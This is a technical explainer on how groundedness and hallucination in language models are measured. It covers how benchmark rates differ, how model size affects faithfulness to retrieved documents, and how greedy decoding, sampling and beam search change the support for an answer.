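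Fan and colleagues raise another objection, arguing that this kind of test partly measures whether a model can follow the instruction to use only the given text. A model that adds a true fact from memory fails the test without having made anything up, which is a good reason not to treat the failure rate as the rate at which models make things up.

### Right on the essentials, wrong on a detail

Stolfo reported results separately for correct answers, which neither HalluHard nor FACTS Grounding does. The nearest recent equivalent is another test in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, FACTS Multimodal, where the source is an image. For each of about 1,500 questions, people listed the facts a good answer must include. A judge model then decided whether the answer covered those facts, and whether it contradicted the list, the image or common knowledge.

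In one case, the image was a mural of the first nine letters of the alphabet, with the H and I in yellow to spell "HI". The model included all four essential facts, but it also said the artist's signature was in white in the corner of the mural, when it was in black below the mural. The answer got full marks for coverage but failed because of the contradiction.

Gemini 3 Pro covered the essentials in 68.4% of its answers, but only 46.1% of its answers did so without a contradiction. If the coverage figure is the share of answers that passed, about a third of the answers that covered the essentials also contained something false. The same calculation gives 26% for GPT-5, 37% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 56% for Grok 4.

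The true shares are probably somewhat lower, because the judge flagged almost a quarter more contradictions than people did in the answers used to validate it. But the test counts only contradictions, so it misses invented details that don't conflict with the list, the image or common knowledge. Stolfo's method would count those details as ungrounded.

### Summaries

Vectara, which sells question-answering and search software to businesses, runs a widely used leaderboard for summaries. Models summarize articles that Vectara supplies, and the company's own classifier, HHEM, judges each summary as a whole for consistency with its article. Vectara has since replaced the articles with a larger and harder set intended to challenge models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. A model's rates of inconsistent summaries on the old and new sets can't be compared. The company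 also has a commercial interest in the problem it measures.

Automatic judges of summaries can also struggle with subtle errors. For *FaithBench* (2025), human experts labelled summaries that ten models had written and that popular detectors had disagreed about. Most of the detectors were right only about half the time. This is partly because detectors that disagree about a summary cannot all be right, so the figure is little guide to their accuracy on ordinary summaries. But if the best models rarely make obvious errors, disputed cases like these could decide how they rank on a leaderboard.

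### Why these rates do not fit on one scale

The same text can look good or bad depending on whether a test counts individual claims or whole answers. Suppose a model writes answers of ten claims each, and each claim has an independent 3% chance of being unsupported. About 3% of claims would then be unsupported, but about 26% of answers would contain at least one unsupported claim.

That 26% happens to match Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate on FACTS Grounding, so the model could be failing a quarter of the requests with only a few unsupported claims in every hundred. At HalluHard's rate of about 30% per claim, 97% of ten-claim answers would fail. Real errors cluster, which would lower both the 26% and the 97%, but the gap between per-claim and per-answer rates would remain large.

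The difficulty of the questions also affects the rate, even when the unit is the same. OpenAI published rates of 0.6% to 5.7% for five of its models with web browsing, including GPT-5-thinking and o3, on LongFact and FActScore, which break long answers into individual facts and check them. The newer GPT-5.2 had a rate of 46% on the HalluHard subjects scored by claim.

Both results could be right. Fan and colleagues point out that LongFact uses topics with extensive web coverage, whereas they looked for niche ones. Another difference is that the older tests check whether a fact is true, while HalluHard checks whether its cited source supports it.

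Benchmarks that models answer from memory measure something other than groundedness. AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, contains expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, which models answer without any documents. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

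Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 10. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Another model answers 20 correctly, also gets 30 wrong and declines 50, so its rate is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. The rate helps show whether a model admits that it doesn't know something, but not whether it keeps to a document.

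A model that knows more facts won't necessarily keep to a document. In the FACTS results, o3 answered 57% of the memory questions correctly, compared with 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the models had a document to work from, 36% of o3's responses passed, compared with 70% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

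## Are the answers of larger models better grounded?

Larger models usually write better-grounded answers, mainly because they are better at finding facts in the documents they receive. In most recent tests, this gain shrinks as models grow. Larger models may be just as likely as smaller ones to invent something that isn't in the documents, and they are often more likely to depart from a document that contradicts what they learned in training.

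### Pythia and Falcon

Stolfo compared Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters with Falcon 40B and 180B. Most sentences by Pythia 70M and Pythia 410M had no support in either the documents or the training data. Their answers still occasionally contained an expected string, which Stolfo suggests could come from simple word patterns rather than from using the documents or stored facts. For example, a model that names the Pacific Ocean in every answer about a coast will sometimes be right.

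The share of grounded sentences showed no clear trend across Pythia models from 1 to 12 billion parameters, but it rose clearly with Falcon 40B and 180B. About 25% of the sentences in Falcon 180B's correct answers were still ungrounded, compared with nearly half for Pythia 12B on ASQA.

These results don't clearly show that size improves groundedness. The Pythia models give the cleaner comparison because their developers trained every size on the same text, and going from 1B to 12B parameters made no clear difference. The large gain came with the switch to Falcon, a different model family with different training data, and Stolfo searched a substitute corpus for support for Falcon's sentences. Size may matter mostly above 12 billion parameters, or something else about Falcon may have improved its answers.

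Falcon 180B's remaining errors are also harder to spot. Asked who did the artwork for Pink Floyd's *The Wall*, it correctly named Gerald Scarfe, then described a hammer in the foreground of the album cover, which has no hammer. Asked where in New York the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based, it correctly placed Adriana Trigiani in Greenwich Village, but added that she was born and raised in New York City, although she was born in Virginia. Because both responses answer the question correctly, a reader who only wants that answer has little reason to doubt the rest.

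### Three sizes of PaLM

Aksitov and colleagues avoided mixing model families by testing three sizes of Google's PaLM, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Their questions came from QReCC, a collection of dialogues in which a user asks several related questions. For each final question, QReCC supplies the web page that contains the answer. They filtered out dialogues with long pages, one-word answers and other problems, then picked 100 of the remaining 324. In one example, a user asks when Alan Kulwicki started racing, and then whether he was able to race cars at 13. According to the page, he began racing karts at 13.

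They ran each model at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and 0 amounts to greedy decoding. They also varied the prompt. Some versions included the right page, some added one or two other pages to it, and some left it out or replaced it with a page that didn't contain the answer. Some versions omitted the earlier dialogue.

Each setup received two automatic scores. Attribution, A, is the share of replies that the right page supports according to an entailment model. For sensibleness, S, a PaLM model rated whether each reply made sense in the dialogue. Aksitov and colleagues combined the two:

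F1 = 2 × A × S ÷ (A + S)

The result is low if either score is low. For example, 90% attribution with 50% sensibleness gives 64%, whereas 70% on both gives 70%.

When the prompt contained the right page and the full dialogue, the setups fell into four bands, from the lowest F1 to the highest:

1. 8B at temperature 0.7
2. 8B at temperature 0, and 62B at 0.7
3. 62B at temperature 0, and 540B at 0.7
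4. 540B at temperature 0

Making the model about eight times larger therefore helped about as much as lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0. These bands describe F1, so they don't show how much of the gain came from attribution alone, but Aksitov and colleagues report that larger models did much better on both scores.

Including the right page and the earlier dialogue affected groundedness more than model size or temperature did. This is partly a result of how the test works, since a model that hasn't seen a page can match it only if it learned the same facts in training. But the result is useful for choosing between a larger model and a better search system, because no model tested was large enough to make up for missing evidence. Each percentage is based on 100 dialogues, so its margin of error is up to about 10 points, though comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because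 they all used the same dialogues.

Aksitov and colleagues also tested whether a small model could match a larger one if it generated several replies to choose from. They ran PaLM 8B with seven different prompts for each dialogue, discarded the replies that scored low on sensibleness, and kept the remaining reply with the strongest support. The chosen replies had about the same F1 as ordinary replies from PaLM 540B.

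This result is limited because all seven prompts contained the right page, so the small model never had to answer after a failed search. The same scores were also used to pick and grade the replies, which favors the picked ones. The model that rated sensibleness was itself large, so the system as a whole still took a lot of compute. Aksitov and colleagues proposed a practical version, in which an 8B model answers from several pages found by a search engine, but they didn't test it. The experiment does suggest that PaLM 8B could often write a well-supported reply in at least one of seven attempts, so its weakness was partly inconsistency.

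Adding more pages can also make replies less sensible, even as they become better supported. Aksitov and colleagues found this when they limited the length of the prompt, so that more evidence left less room for the dialogue.

### More recent comparisons

Newer models show a similar trend on average. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports a mean faithfulness of 0.61 for models of up to 20 billion parameters, 0.76 for models of 20 to 70 billion, and 0.81 for larger ones. Scores in the smallest group range from 0.20 for SmolLM2 1.7B to 0.81 for Phi-4, which matches the average of the largest group. Size alone predicts a model's score fairly well above 70 billion parameters but hardly at all below 20 billion.

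Training for a specific task can make size matter less. *RSAT* (2026) trains small models to answer questions about tables and cite the parts that support each answer. Its faithfulness scores for two families are as follows:

| Approximate size | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.847 | 0.480 |
| 3B | 0.946 | 0.735 |
| 7–8B | 0.977 | 0.972 |

The smallest Qwen model did better than a Llama model twice its size, but the difference between families almost disappeared at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Scores this close to 1 leave little room for larger models to improve. Tables are also easier to cite than several pages of prose, so scores for long answers probably level off at a larger model size.

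*Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (Kelber, Jobst and colleagues, 2026) tested long answers to 108 scientific questions that each require several papers. Its citation score combines precision and recall, comparing the papers cited in each answer with a reference list. With the same search system, Llama 3.2 3B scored 17.7% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.9%. After further training on scientific questions and answers, versions of the 3B model scored between 20% and 24%. The paper also quotes a score of 42.8% for OpenScholar, an 8B model with its own search system. Better training and search therefore seem to help more than moving from 3B to 8B, although citing the right papers doesn't guarantee that they support every sentence.

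Retrieved documents also made both models' writing worse, especially the smaller model's. On a scale from 1 to 5, judge models gave the 3B model's answers an average of 4.19 without documents and 3.72 with them. The 8B model's average fell less, from 4.32 to 4.04. Neither model could produce a verifiable citation without documents, so the documents were still necessary. Kelber and colleagues suggest that long prompts with several passages make writing harder for small models.

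### Finding facts and inventing them

Roig tested 35 models from seven families, with between 1 and 480 billion parameters, and measured their ability to find stated facts separately from their tendency to invent missing ones. Every model answered questions about collections of 32,000 tokens, and some also about collections of 128,000 and 200,000. Roig ran every setup eight times at each of four temperatures, processing 172 billion tokens in total.

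Roig works at the company Kamiwaza AI, and all the results come from Roig's own test method, which nobody else has replicated on these models. The questions have short answers, such as a name or a number, so the test measures how well a model reads and whether it indicates when the requested information is missing, but not how well it writes long answers.

These are the results for the three sizes of Llama 3.1 with 32,000 tokens of documents, at the temperature where each model was most accurate overall:

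| Model | Finds a stated fact | Combines facts from several documents | Invents an answer when there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 34% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 73% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95% | 86% | 27% |

Reading improved at every step, most of all when the answer required several documents. The fabrication rate rose and then fell.

Suppose someone asks each model 100 questions about facts in the documents and 100 about things the documents don't cover. Llama 3.1 8B finds 67 of the facts and invents 40 answers. The 70B model finds 90 facts and invents 53 answers, which is 23 more correct answers but also 13 more invented ones. If an invented answer is twice as harmful as a missed fact, there is no gain in switching from 8B to 70B. The 405B model does better than both smaller models on both counts, finding 95 facts and inventing 27 answers.

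With 128,000 tokens of documents, the 70B model's overall accuracy fell from 70% to 42%, slightly below the 8B model's 44%. The 405B model was still the most accurate of the three at 58%, but its fabrication rate of 31% was almost the same as the 8B model's 32%. Larger models may therefore have a much smaller advantage on long documents than on short ones.

Roig concludes that model family predicts fabrication better than size does. The clearest evidence is that GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B found about the same share of stated facts (91% and 90%), but GLM 4.5 Air fabricated answers to 6% of the unanswerable questions and Llama 3.1 70B to 53%. In the Qwen3 family, the fabrication rate fell only from 22% at 14 billion parameters to 20% at 235 billion.

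Training can change how often a model invents answers, even when size and family stay the same. The original Qwen3 4B invented answers to 57% of the unanswerable questions, while a later version of the same size did so for 26%. Doubling the size had a similar effect. Qwen3 8B invented answers to 27% of these questions, although it found only slightly more of the stated facts than the original 4B (82% compared with 80%). This fits Roig's suggestion that models learn separately to find facts and to indicate that a fact is missing.

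However, the results don't show that size is irrelevant. All seven models with fabrication rates below 10% have at least 80 billion parameters. The GLM and MiniMax models did well at every size tested, but Roig tested no small ones. Roig is also wrong to treat Llama 3.1 405B and 8B as similar, since the larger model's rate of 27% is a third lower than the smaller model's 40%. A fairer reading is that a large model can have a low fabrication rate if its training encourages one, and that no small model in this test had one.

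For some of these models, "size" can mean either the total number of parameters or the number used for each token. Qwen3 Next, a mixture-of-experts model, has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them per token. Its overall accuracy was 94%, compared with 85% for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. Groundedness could depend on either count, and Roig's results don't separate their effects.

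Small models did much worse in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), which gave models of up to 7 billion parameters a passage guaranteed to contain the answer. They failed to extract it 85% to 100% of the time, most often because they ignored the passage entirely. Adding passages also led the models to give wrong answers to 42% to 64% of the questions they had answered correctly without them. Such high failure rates can't be typical of all small models, because Llama 3.2 3B found about half of the stated facts in Roig's documents and the later version of Qwen3 4B found 88%. In both studies, though, reading improved with size.

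### When a document contradicts the model

Researchers test whether a model follows an incorrect document by putting a false statement in the prompt and checking whether the model repeats it or gives the answer it learned in training. Larger models often follow the prompt less in these tests.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts that state a falsehood, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask for the capital of Poland. They used 47,299 such prompts about capitals and about 1,900 on athletes, authors, companies and official languages. Larger models gave the memorized answer (Warsaw, in this example) more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 across all the topics.

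Much of this correlation seems to exist because small models never learned the fact. Even without a false statement in the prompt, Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of a single book in the test. When the prompt contained a false statement, they could only repeat the name in it, so their answers are little evidence of how well they read the prompt. The correlation was about 0.8 for book authors and company founders, but only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, most of which even models of 1.4 billion parameters could recall.

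Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, removed this difference by testing each model only on facts it had already answered correctly. They wrote 3,462 false claims in 19 ways each, from a plain statement to a sarcastic remark. After each claim they asked two yes-or-no questions, one about the true fact and one about the false claim, to catch models that simply prefer to answer "no". The main measure was the context-following rate:

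context-following rate = C ÷ (C + M)

C is the number of times the model agreed with the claim in the prompt, and M is the number of times it kept to its memorized answer. Du and colleagues left out mixed responses.

Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed the prompt less often than smaller ones, even though the small models had the facts too. The smallest instruction-tuned Gemma 3, with 1 billion parameters, followed it almost every time. Du and colleagues speculate that more parameters allow a model to store facts more firmly. But the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models followed the prompt at a high and fairly stable rate from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, so larger models don't always follow the prompt less.

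The claims in this test came from a user rather than a document. Models were more likely to accept a claim attributed to a reference work such as the World Factbook than one introduced as something "my brother believes". A retrieved document is usually more like a reference work than a brother's opinion, so the models might follow one more often than they accepted claims overall in this test.

The same tendency appears outside short factual questions. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) finds that larger models keep more closely to their parametric knowledge both when answering questions and when writing code. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* that disbelief reduced the share of faithful summaries by 7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 26 points for the 70B version, a difference they link mainly to post-training.

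However, *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) found that larger models were generally more faithful to their input when turning structured facts into text in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. This was despite their being better at recognizing whether the input was true. Small models judged its truth with 33% to 36% accuracy, where guessing would give about 33%, so disbelief can't explain their errors. These findings may differ from the earlier results because restating a few facts leaves less room for a memorized answer than answering a direct question does.

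The length of the source also matters. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that supported the same false claim. All 31 models became more likely to give the answer in the prompt, with a median increase of 19 percentage points and a maximum of 57. Documents in real systems look more like this passage than like a single sentence, so single-sentence tests probably exaggerate how often models give a memorized answer instead of the one in the source.

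Small changes in a prompt's wording can outweigh the effect of model size. For Qwen3 14B, the share of memorized answers changed by up to 95 percentage points depending on whether the prompt asked a question or began a sentence with "Of course". A comparison of model sizes that uses only one wording could therefore find a trend that would weaken or reverse with another.

### Irrelevant text

Search results usually contain text irrelevant to the question. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly such text affects a model's next word. They tested seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and confirmed their findings on Pythia models of up to 12 billion.

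The measure relies on the score that a model gives each possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. For a token t, the effect of adding text to the prompt is

Δ(t) = score of t with the text − score of t without it

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Germany is". If the researchers put the word "Calculator" in front of it and the score of "Calculator" as the next word goes up, the model has started to favor the word simply because it appeared earlier. Kukreja and colleagues call this contextual entrainment. They measured it with different kinds of text in front of the question:

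| Kind of text | Example | Average Δ, 111M model | Average Δ, 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | The capital of Germany is Munich | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Related true statement | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Random word | Calculator | 0.82 | 1.97 |

Raising a token's score by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7 relative to a token whose score stays the same. Taken at face value, the averages mean that a false statement multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by about 16,000 in the smallest model and by 10 in the largest. A random word multiplied its own odds by about 2 in the smallest model and by 7 in the largest.

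The changes follow a power law, E(N) = a × N^b, where N is the number of parameters. The exponent b is −0.33 for false statements and 0.22 for random words, so each doubling of size reduces the pull of a false statement by about 20% and increases the pull of a random word by about 16%. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns from the prompt and at suppressing content that conflicts with stored knowledge. A random word doesn't conflict with stored knowledge, so only the copying affects it.

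Resistance to false statements helps a chatbot that reads unreliable web pages, even though it lowers groundedness when only the document counts as a source. The greater influence of random words has no such benefit, but it is less serious than it sounds because real search results contain irrelevant sentences more often than random words. For irrelevant sentences such as "The water is warm", the exponent is only 0.09, which implies that the influence grows by about half from the smallest model to the largest. A higher score for a wrong word also doesn't mean that the model will write it. The study looked at single next words from models of up to 13 billion parameters, not at long answers.

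Long answers showed a related problem when *Healthier LLMs* (2026) tested medium and large models on public health questions, using retrieved guidance. Judges passed about 88% to 97% of the answers for completeness and clarity, but the best model passed on faithfulness only 64% of the time. Many answers included retrieved guidance that the question didn't call for, especially when the relevant passage came late in the prompt. Stolfo's checker would probably count this material as grounded because it comes from the retrieved text. Greater size helped the models include the guidance that was needed much more than it helped them omit guidance that wasn't.

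### Compressed documents

Some systems compress long documents before a model answers from them. In *When Less is More* (2026), one language model, the compressor, turns a text into a small set of vectors, and another, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the text word for word. The study used Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 compressors with 0.6 to 90 billion parameters, all paired with the same 8-billion-parameter decoder in the main experiments.

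The researchers tested what survived by asking questions about the reconstructed text. Some questions were about planted facts that contradict common knowledge, such as Einstein being born in France, and others were about relations, such as who did what to whom. The table shows some of the results for texts that the compressor had shortened to a quarter of their length. Word overlap is measured with BLEU, a standard measure of how closely two texts match.

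| Compressor | Word overlap | Planted facts kept | Relations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

The largest compressors matched the most words but lost the most meaning. This is possible because a text can keep nearly all its words and still state a different fact. For example, larger compressors tended to turn "the white strawberry" into "the red strawberry", which replaces an unusual detail with a typical one, and "Alice hit Bob" into "Bob hit Alice", which keeps all the words but changes who did what.

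The losses also lowered question-answering scores. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, a model scored 33% with the original documents and 9% without any. It scored 24% with text from the 0.6B compressor and 15% with text from the 32B compressor. Even the best compressor lost much of the benefit of having documents.

The researchers found that vectors from larger compressors leave the decoder with a larger number of plausible continuations, which would make it easier for the decoder to replace an original detail with a typical one. The pattern remained when they changed the decoder, the training text and the balance between the training objectives, although using the same training recipe for every size may still have favored the smaller compressors.

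These results apply directly only to systems that compress their documents in this way. A model with the full document in its prompt can look back at "white strawberry" while it writes. The largest Llama model Roig tested found 95% of stated facts under those conditions, so size doesn't generally make models worse at reading. The compression results are more relevant when a model has only a partial or blurred record of the source, because a typical detail can then most easily replace the real one.

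### Why size can help or harm

Larger models are better readers, and they also store more facts. Whether their answers become more grounded depends on which of these changes has more effect on the question at hand. A simple formula shows how they can cancel out. Let r be the chance that a model finds the relevant fact in the document, k the chance that it has a conflicting fact in its weights, and o the chance that the stored fact wins when the model has both. Then

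share of answers that follow the document = r × (1 − k × o)

In Roig's results, r is 67% for Llama 3.1 8B and 95% for 405B. If the documents contradict widely known facts, k might be, for illustration, 30% for the small model and 80% for the large one, and o might be 20% and 40%. The small model would then follow the document in 63% of its answers and the large one in 65%. The large model's r is 28 points higher, but conflicts with its stored facts would remove almost all of that advantage.

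If the documents contain private facts instead, such as the rent in a particular contract, neither model has a conflicting fact. Then k is zero and the shares are 67% and 95%. Size should therefore help most with internal company documents, patient records, recent news and other material that wasn't in the training data. Roig's invented companies are an extreme case of such material, which is one reason his tests show such a strong effect of size on reading.

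Size should help least when a document corrects or contradicts something that appears often in training data, such as an old software manual or the name of a former champion. Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of their 31 models were more likely to give a memorized answer instead of the document's when the country in question had a name that is common in ordinary text. The relationship disappeared for Qwen3 14B and 32B. One possible reason is that Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, so even rarely mentioned countries appeared often enough for the model to memorize their capitals well. If so, longer training could have the same effect as greater size, and there may be fewer and fewer facts on which models have no strong memorized answer to compete with the document.

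Experiments in *That's Deprecated!* fit this account. They altered a model's internal activations to push it toward either its parametric knowledge or the prompt. Larger models were harder to shift on programming tasks that the training data probably covered well, but easier to push toward the prompt on material that was rarer in training. The paper attributes the second result to weaker stored knowledge and a better ability to follow instructions.

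When the documents don't contain the answer, a larger model's better reading can help it recognize this. It still has to say so instead of making up an answer, and its greater stored knowledge gives it more material for a plausible one. The fabrication rate for Llama 3.1 went from 40% to 53% to 27% as model size increased, which suggests that either effect can outweigh the other. The difference between the two versions of Qwen3 4B shows that training also matters at a fixed size.

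Because Stolfo also counts support from the training data, some of the improvement with Falcon 40B and 180B could come from better stored knowledge rather than better use of the documents. The same models might show a smaller improvement if only support from the documents counted.

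## How do greedy decoding, sampling and beam search change groundedness?

Beam search gave the best-supported correct answers in Stolfo's test, at least partly because it copied more from the documents and produced shorter answers. Sampling usually lowers groundedness somewhat compared with greedy decoding, but in most instruction-tuned models the difference is small. However, greedy decoding can leave a model stuck repeating itself, because it always takes the most probable token.

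### Temperature and greedy decoding

Suppose a model has written "The Brisbane Broncos last won a premiership in" and has to choose a year. It gives every candidate a score, and the decoding program turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of candidate i and T is the temperature, then

probability of i = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ (sum of exp(z_j ÷ T) over all candidates j)

Dividing by a small T widens the gaps between the scores, which favors the leading candidate. Say "2006", the year in the retrieved document, has a score of 2, while "2000" has 1 and "1998" has 0. The probabilities, rounded to whole percentages, are then:

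| Temperature | "2006" | "2000" | "1998" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The formula doesn't work at T = 0, so programs treat that setting as an instruction to take the top-scoring token.

A low temperature helps when the model gives the supported token the highest probability. In this example, greedy decoding always writes 2006, while sampling at temperature 1 gets the year wrong a third of the time. But if the model had misread the document and the scores of "2006" and "2000" were swapped, greedy decoding would always be wrong, while sampling would be right 24% of the time. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) warns that greedy decoding, beam search and low temperatures can all entrench a probable but false continuation, because each later token depends on the ones before it.

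Small risks also add up over a long answer. If every token carried an independent 1% chance of an unsupported draw, the chance of at least one in 100 tokens would be

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

With a risk of 0.1% per token, the chance of at least one bad draw would still be almost 10%. In practice, the risk varies between tokens. Most carry hardly any because they complete a word or a stock phrase, and the risk is concentrated in names, dates and numbers. Draws also aren't independent, and one bad draw makes others more likely. For example, a model that has wrongly drawn "2000" may go on to describe that year's final. Errors therefore appear in fewer answers than the formula implies, but an affected answer tends to contain several.

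### Nucleus sampling

Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to total 100%, and draws from that set. With p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, "2006" and "2000" together reach 91%, so "1998" drops out and the other two rise to 73% and 27%. With p = 0.6, only "2006" remains, so the result is the same as greedy decoding. Top-k sampling works similarly but keeps a fixed number of tokens, such as 40, however the probability is spread among them.

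Cutting the tail removes absurd tokens more reliably than plausible wrong ones. "2000" remains at p = 0.9, and a reader is unlikely to notice the error. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) makes the same argument about questions on images, where the lower-ranked candidates that remain can have less support in the picture than the top one. In its test of Qwen2.5-VL 3B, 34% of answers contained hallucinations with either greedy decoding or beam search, compared with 35% and 38% for two sampling rules that cut the tail in other ways.

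### Why beam search favors copied text

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, so it can miss a more probable sentence that starts with a less likely token. Suppose an answer can begin with "It", with probability 0.6, or "Brisbane", with probability 0.4. The most likely token after "It" has probability 0.4, so that pair has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. "Broncos" follows "Brisbane" with probability 0.9, so "Brisbane Broncos" has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with "It" and misses the more probable pair. A beam search of width 2 keeps both beginnings, extends each, and ranks "Brisbane Broncos" highest.

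A beam search of width B extends B partial answers at every step and keeps the B most probable results. Programs rank the results by adding log probabilities, which gives the same order as multiplying the probabilities. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), beam search takes B times the computation of greedy decoding, and the partial answers often converge on similar text.

Text copied from the prompt scores well under this rule because it becomes very predictable once it has started. Suppose a model can either quote ten tokens from a document or paraphrase them. The first token of the quotation has a probability of only 0.2, but each of the next nine has a probability of 0.95. The first token of the paraphrase has a probability of 0.5, and each later token has a probability of 0.7.

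- Quotation: 0.2 × 0.95^9 ≈ 0.126
- Own wording: 0.5 × 0.7^9 ≈ 0.020

Greedy decoding would choose the model's own wording because its first token is more probable. The quotation is about six times as probable overall, and beam search finds it as long as its less probable beginning stays among the B candidates kept at each step. A wider beam makes that more likely.

The same arithmetic favors short answers. Each additional token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1, so at 0.8 per token, a ten-token answer has a probability of about 11% and a twenty-token answer about 1%. Many programs correct for this by dividing the score by a function of the length, but the size of the correction varies.

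### Beam search on Pythia 12B

Stolfo compared greedy decoding, nucleus sampling with several values of p, and beam search with widths of 2, 5 and 10. All the answers came from Pythia 12B on ASQA.

The comparison combines correctness with groundedness. Each answer has an exact-match score and a grounded share, the proportion of its sentences that are grounded. Stolfo sets a threshold for the grounded share, changes the exact-match score of every answer below it to 0, and averages the scores. The threshold then rises from lenient to strict. For three invented answers, the calculation would look like this:

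| Answer | Exact-match score | Grounded sentences | Counted at threshold 0 | Counted at 0.5 | Counted at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The average scores for nucleus sampling and greedy decoding fell as the threshold rose. Those for beam search barely fell, and wider beams had smaller drops. With no threshold, however, beam search scored lower than nucleus sampling, meaning its answers contained fewer of the expected strings. Beam search scored higher only when unsupported sentences counted against an answer.

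A nearly flat line means that the beam-search answers that contained the expected strings had support for almost all their sentences. The line doesn't measure how well the wrong answers were supported, because they score 0 at every threshold.

Part of the flatness could come from length, because beam search wrote shorter answers. If every sentence has an independent 80% chance of being supported, whatever the decoding strategy, a one-sentence answer passes the strictest threshold 80% of the time and a three-sentence answer 51%. Beam search could therefore look better at that threshold even if its individual sentences were no better supported. Comparing answers of equal length would separate the effect of length from that of decoding strategy.

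Stolfo's proposed explanation is that beam search favors sequences that have already appeared in the input, which here includes the retrieved documents. But the sentence that completes this argument in the preprint says that greedy decoding and nucleus sampling might give grounded sentences a higher probability. Stolfo probably meant beam search, since the previous sentence is about beam search and the results also support that reading.

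### Better grounding or more quotation?

Stolfo tested the explanation by measuring how much each decoding strategy copied. One measure is the length of the longest stretch of characters an answer shares with a retrieved document, divided by the answer's length. Another is the share of the answer's words that don't occur in any of the documents in the prompt.

Wider beams generally produced shorter answers, with the longest copied stretch making up a larger share of the text. The share of new words fell as nucleus sampling became less random and was much lower still with beam search.

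The first measure rises when answers get shorter, even if the model copies no more text. A copied stretch of 60 characters is 20% of a 300-character answer but 40% of a 150-character one. The share of new words is less affected by length, so it is better evidence that beam search kept closer to the documents' wording.

Quotation helps readers who want to check an answer, because a sentence copied whole from a document is grounded in it by any definition and they can find it there. But the result doesn't show that beam search makes a model better at understanding its documents or connecting facts from them. Some of the measured gain may also come from the checker's bias toward close copies.

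Quotation is least useful when a good answer has to combine documents. If a model is asked who played Galen in *Planet of the Apes*, it could copy a statement that Roddy McDowall returned to the franchise as Galen, then stop. Every sentence would be supported, but the answer would omit Wright King, who played Galen in the 1968 film. Such omissions would also explain why beam search had lower exact-match scores when there was no threshold.

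Stolfo concludes that there may be a trade-off between copying and groundedness, but in these results the two rose together. Beam search seems instead to make answers less complete and less in the model's own words.

### Other comparisons of greedy decoding, beam search and sampling

Stolfo tested decoding on only one model and one question set. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*. They ran models from five families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, using greedy decoding, beam search of width 3 and three kinds of sampling: from all tokens, from the 40 most likely, and from a nucleus of p = 0.95.

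In FaithDial, the models continued a conversation using a supplied piece of knowledge. In TruthfulQA, they answered from memory 817 questions about common misconceptions. The researchers scored the replies in nine ways. One used a language model as a judge, which counted a FaithDial reply as hallucinated if it contradicted the reference material or added to it.

Decoding strategy had a statistically significant effect on all nine measures for FaithDial and on eight of nine for TruthfulQA. Greedy decoding and beam search generally did better than sampling. The exceptions on FaithDial were two measures of similarity in meaning. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest these exceptions could reflect repetitive or degenerate output from models with limited capacity.

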